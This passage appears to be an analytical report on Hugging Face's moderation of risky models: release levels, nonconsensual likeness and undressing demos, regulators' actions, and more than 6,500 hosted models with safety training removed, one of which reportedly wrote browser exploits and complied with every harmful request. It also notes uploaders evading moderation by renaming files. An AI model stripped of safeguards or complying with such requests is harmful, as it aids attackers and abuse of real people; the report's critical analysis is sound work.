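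Hugging Face's general reply is that release doesn't have to be all or nothing. In the newsletter, it argues that having "more levers of control" allows more openness, because developers can share work they might otherwise keep to themselves. Delangue testified to Congress that AI systems need documentation, risk evaluation and safeguards however open or closed they are.

Solaiman gives the most detailed version of this argument. She describes six levels of access:

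- fully closed, where only the developer can use the system
- staged release, where the developer releases it gradually
- hosted access, where people use it through a simple interface
- access through a cloud service or API, which lets other programs send requests to it
- downloadable, where people can get the model but not all of its components, such as the training data
- fully open, where everything is available

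Gating is a separate choice. A developer can gate hosted, cloud or downloadable access, but a fully open system is public by definition.

More open systems are easier to study but harder to control. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019, while it and outside partners researched the risks. Stability AI tried something similar with the image model Stable Diffusion in 2022, but somebody leaked the weights 12 days after the hosted version appeared. Solaiman also accepts part of the case for openness, namely that whoever controls access makes important decisions for everyone else, which concentrates power, and that views about what to restrict vary between cultures.

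Another option under her framework is to keep the phishing model's weights private and let approved users generate test emails through a hosted demo. The researcher could then watch for suspicious requests and cut off users, which is impossible once they have the weights. Neither the newsletter nor the current policy lists this as a measure, and with GPT-4chan, Hugging Face at first did the opposite by turning off the demo and leaving the weights up. The main drawback is that a hosted model needs computing power for as long as people use it and someone to monitor their requests, whereas sharing a file on the Hub takes little effort.

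## Enforcement since 2023 and the criticism from safety researchers

By November 2023 Hugging Face had enforced its consent rule for Xi Jinping but not for Joe Biden, then the US president. A co-founder who removed one of the Xi singing models cited the company's ban on impersonation without consent as well as the licence. The Hub still hosted similar models of Biden, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*. The licence may not have applied to the Biden models, but the consent rule did, unless Biden had agreed to them.

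404 Media asked whether Hugging Face was treating Xi differently, because the company had confirmed weeks earlier that China had blocked its site. A more mundane explanation may be that someone complained about the Xi models and no one complained about the others. That would still be a problem, because enforcement of a consent rule shouldn't depend on whether a person's supporters notice violations and complain.

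### The models that moved from Civitai

The likeness models that Civitai's users moved to the Hub in 2025 were a much larger test. Civitai had banned the models under pressure from payment processors. Even before the ban, its users had begun organising on the chat service Discord to save them. Some used a program, also hosted on the Hub, to upload Civitai models in batches.

404 Media found the copies with help from Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, University of Zurich researchers who had collected data from Civitai for a study. Their spreadsheet listed the name, old address and hash (a fingerprint calculated from a file's contents) of at least 50,000 deleted likeness models. The people saving the models ran a separate website where searching for any of these details brought up a description, sample pictures and a link to the copy on the Hub. 404 Media entered the researchers' records there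 and followed the links to more than 5,000 models, about a tenth of those Civitai had deleted. The real number may have been higher, because this method could only find models that appeared in both collections.

The generic file names on the Hub hid the models mainly from people who might object to them. An actress who searched for her own name would find nothing, and a visitor who came across the page would have no reason to report it. People who wanted the model could look it up on the other website.

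Renaming a file doesn't change its hash, so Hugging Face could have found renamed copies by comparing the researchers' list with the files on its site. This check would have caught exact copies without anyone reporting them, though an uploader can defeat it by altering the file slightly. 404 Media asked several times whether and how the company planned to moderate the models, and got no reply.

### What Hugging Face removed

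Transformer looked at the same collection about a week later and found that some of it was not hidden. Dozens of files had explicit names, and one model was for making sexual content with a teenage-looking likeness of an actress. A reverse image search on the model's preview pictures returned photographs of her as a child. The model had been on the Hub for almost five months, since before Civitai's ban, so the sudden arrival of thousands of files can't explain why Hugging Face had missed it.

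Brigitte Tousignant, the company's head of communications, replied that its team was "always working on identifying content that goes against our guidelines". She asked people to report such content on the site or by email, but didn't answer when Transformer asked whether the company was looking for it. In its 2023 ethics newsletter, Hugging Face had accepted responsibility as a host for "potentially amplifying harm" and said it was taking steps to identify the highest-risk models, which suggests a more active approach than relying on user reports.

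Transformer then sent links to every model in its article. By 24 July Hugging Face had removed some of them, but a video model whose description mentioned a film the actress made at 15 was still there. The most prolific uploaders kept their accounts, and a brief search found many more pornographic likeness models from the same people. This is the least defensible part of the response, because only a few users seem to have uploaded much of the collection, and checking the rest of an account after finding one bad file would have taken little work.

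By June 2026 Hugging Face had also removed the model of the teenage-looking actress and some or all of the content from the accounts Transformer had identified, although most of the accounts still existed. But Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported that another user was hosting more than a dozen tools for making fake nudes of prominent people in and around politics, including members of Congress and a senior American judge. The file names showed that the tools were meant for a pornographic image generator, so a keyword search would have found them.

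### Demos that undress ordinary people

Likeness models mostly depict celebrities, because someone has to decide that a person is famous enough to make a model of. Image-editing demos can depict anyone whose photograph the user has. In its July 2026 audit, the European non-profit AI Forensics examined Spaces, the Hub's hosted demos. It gathered up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 tasks and had a language model read the code of those that produce pictures or video. Only 3% checked their output, and none checked the user's prompt or photograph.

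The few Spaces with a check typically used a filter for sexually explicit images. Such a filter can't detect whether the person shown has consented, so it also blocks consensual erotica, which AI Forensics doesn't object to. Blocking some legitimate pictures seems reasonable for a demo that edits photographs of strangers.

AI Forensics also put up its own image-editing Spaces, which were not advertised as sexual, and recorded what people asked for. Users got an error message instead of a picture. In a week the researchers collected 1,081 different requests in 33 languages, of which 73% were sexual. Among the sexual requests, 83% sought to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the photograph, and 6.7%, or roughly 50 requests, targeted a minor.

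The researchers call the 73% a lower bound for this reason, but that seems too strong. An AI model classified the requests, and the researchers checked only a subset by hand. Users who got an error message might also have reworded their request and tried again, and so been counted twice. And people turned away by better-known tools may have been especially likely to try an unfamiliar one. The experiment shows that many people use these demos to undress women, but not what share of all image editing on the Hub is sexual.

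Recognisable people appeared in only 3.6% of the requests. Most of the others looked like ordinary people, though some of the photographs may have been AI-generated. This matters for enforcement because a demo processes an ordinary woman's picture without leaving anything on the Hub for her to find. The consent rule forbids the result, but there is no model of her that she could report.

Senator Maggie Hassan raised the findings with Delangue in a letter from the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026). According to press reports she cited, Hugging Face had acknowledged a "gap" in how some developers of image-editing tools adopted safeguards and said it was working on it. The company had also said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform was not technically possible. Hassan asked whether it had tried and how many Spaces it had removed or otherwise acted against,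 and requested answers by 20 August 2026.

The technical objection is plausible for the whole platform, since developers write their own Spaces and one filter would not suit them all. But Hugging Face could start with the most popular image editors and require each to have a filter. It has much more control over Spaces than over downloaded models, because it supplies the computing power for many of these demos and can shut them down.

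### Australia's duty on uploaders

The strongest outside pressure came from Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner. In November 2025, eSafety (2025) announced that Hugging Face had changed its terms after the regulator raised concerns about its compliance with Australian law. Australians had downloaded models from sites like the Hub and used them to make child sexual exploitation material, including depictions of real children and abuse survivors.

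The legal basis is eSafety's *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024), which has a category for "model distribution platforms", meaning services that offer machine learning models and let users upload them. eSafety called such platforms "gatekeepers", much like app stores. This appeals to regulators because they can deal with one host instead of thousands of uploaders, many of them anonymous or abroad. eSafety had just used this approach with a video chat app that let adults contact children. After it wrote to Apple and Google, both removed the app from their stores.

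The comparison with app stores is weaker after a removal. A removed app may stop working if its developer shuts down the service behind it, as the chat app's developer did in Australia, but a downloaded model needs no such service. Precautions before upload therefore matter more, and the new clause on child exploitation and pro-terror material applies at that stage. Once Hugging Face learns of a breach, from user reports or its own safety work, it must enforce the clause. If it doesn't, eSafety can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

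Sources disagree about who the duty applies to. eSafety said in November that it covers "all account holders", and repeated this in its January 2026 briefing, *Unlawful Material Codes and Standards*. ConductAtlas labels the clause as one for "Australian users", but the sentence it quotes uses only "you must" and mentions no country. eSafety is very probably right. A duty on Australian uploaders alone would also make little sense, since Australians can download models uploaded from anywhere.

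The Australian standard is narrower. It applies to foreign services only to the extent that they serve people in Australia, so eSafety may have little power over a model that Australians can't reach. The worldwide duty therefore rests on Hugging Face's own terms, which the company can change. The content policy is still dated April 2025, seven months before eSafety's announcement. Hugging Face either added the duty without updating the date or made the change well before the regulator announced it.

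The duty doesn't cover adults. eSafety can seek the removal of a particular abusive image of an adult, but according to its January briefing, these codes and standards can't address systemic abuse of that kind. Another Australian code, eSafety's *Schedule 6 Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code* (2025), also has a category for model distribution platforms. But the codes on age-restricted material are only meant to keep children from seeing explicit images, and don't stop anyone from generating them.

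European law may cover adults sooner. In June 2026 the European Parliament approved a ban on AI systems designed to make intimate images without consent, and on systems that lack reasonable safeguards against this. The ban was due to take effect on 2 December if the EU's member governments adopted it. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, warned that it would not address the real problem, because the tools on Hugging Face don't have to be apps. But the ban on systems without reasonable safeguards, as AI Forensics describes it, could cover many of the unfiltered demos. Who would be responsible for them is less clear, because the ban targets the companies that develop such systems and the people who use them, while the developer of a free demo may be a hobbyist and Hugging Face only the host.

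The UK has passed legislation against distributing tools for sexual deepfakes, but it was still awaiting implementation in June 2026, according to Transformer. In July, Loupia (2026) reported in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* that France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, had referred AI Forensics' findings to the European Commission, the police reporting service Pharos and the media regulator Arcom.

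### Models without safety training

Developers usually train language models to refuse dangerous requests, but people with the weights can undo much of that training. In July 2026 the Hub hosted more than 6,500 models whose tags indicated that their safeguards had been removed, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). That was roughly one in 450 models on the site. The count excludes modified models without such tags, but it probably includes several versions of some models, because uploaders often post the same model in different sizes and formats.

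Removing refusals doesn't give a model new knowledge, so the danger depends on what it could already do. In September 2026 Anthropic tested a recent open-weight model and found that it wrote working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, the model complied with every harmful request once the researchers had removed its safety restrictions.

Hugging Face's policy bars content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access" to systems, as quoted by ConductAtlas. In early October the company took down a version of the same model whose name advertised it for offensive cyber use. Another version from the same uploader, with its safeguards removed, stayed on the Hub, though users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Other developers' models also stayed up, including one described as "built for offensive cybersecurity", whose creators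 said they had tested it by generating working malware. Hugging Face didn't explain to Stokel-Walker why it treated the models differently.

Security professionals also use "offensive" for authorised attacks that test a client's defences, so the word alone doesn't prove a criminal purpose. That makes it hard to see why one model had to be removed. If the name was the reason, the uploader could avoid the rule by choosing a blander name, as the people who saved the Civitai models did.

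Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing safety training, told Stokel-Walker that it merely turns a model into "an answering machine". This is a fair point about intention, since people may want an unrestricted model for fiction, security work or to avoid needless refusals. But it has little bearing on a model that can write exploits, because the danger comes from the answers themselves. Andrew Arditi, whose 2024 research helped explain how models refuse requests, said he felt "a bit torn".

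Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepted that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but he saw a difference between that and offering finished models to everyone. The disagreement is much the same as the one over GPT-4chan in 2022, though the possible harm is larger.

### The later 4chan models

A 2025 release offers a small test of whether Hugging Face treats similar models alike. In *GPT4chan Series Release*, the user v2ray announced two language models trained on 4chan posts, mostly from 2023, and linked to seven versions of them on the Hub. v2ray says that, despite the name, the data exclude /pol/, the board used for GPT-4chan. v2ray also asks people to use the models only for research and to moderate the output before putting it online.

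Hosting these models is therefore not clearly inconsistent with blocking GPT-4chan. They were trained on different data, and v2ray doesn't describe releasing bots on anyone. But Hugging Face said it blocked GPT-4chan in 2022 because it couldn't ensure research-only use, and that reason applies to these models too. The training data and Kilcher's conduct therefore explain the different treatment better than the stated reason does.

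### Acting after the copies have spread

The main safety objection to Hugging Face's approach is that a report usually comes after people have downloaded the model, and nobody can recall those copies. The site's 2022 terms of service add a legal obstacle, because making a repository public gives every user a perpetual and irrevocable licence to reproduce and adapt the content through the site. If the uploader later closes the account, Hugging Face doesn't delete other users' copies. According to ConductAtlas, the licence was still irrevocable in 2026, even if the owner later made the repository private.

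An irrevocable license clause protects companies that build products on an open model, because the developer can't later withdraw permission. But it also means that a developer who discovers a dangerous ability after release can't withdraw the permission already given or take back the files.

AI Forensics' lead researcher argued that lacking "the means or will to moderate" doesn't free Hugging Face from responsibility for predictable outcomes. Lack of means is also becoming a weaker excuse, because the company passed $100 million in annualised revenue in June 2026 and Nvidia has since agreed to buy it. *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal* (Taha, 2026) reported that Nvidia promised to keep the platform open and not to require its own hardware, commitments that would still allow much stricter moderation.

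Defenders of open access reply that outsiders need models and code to find faults in them. The evidence against Hugging Face supports this argument. AI Forensics could read the demos' code because it was public, and Anthropic could test what happened without safety restrictions because it had the weights. Openness can also help with defence, since a security team testing its own systems may need a model that will write an attack.

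But registered access would preserve most of these benefits, as it would have with GPT-4chan. Hugging Face could act on some models before the first download without judging how dangerous they are. Uploaders themselves tagged more than 6,500 models as having their safeguards removed, so the site could automatically gate new models with those tags until somebody had looked at them. Some uploaders would drop the tags, but then fewer people would find their models by browsing.

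Such a gate would need manual approval, which could delay a student with a harmless project. The delay wouldn't be justified for most models, but it seems a minor drawback for one that its uploader advertises as a cyberweapon.
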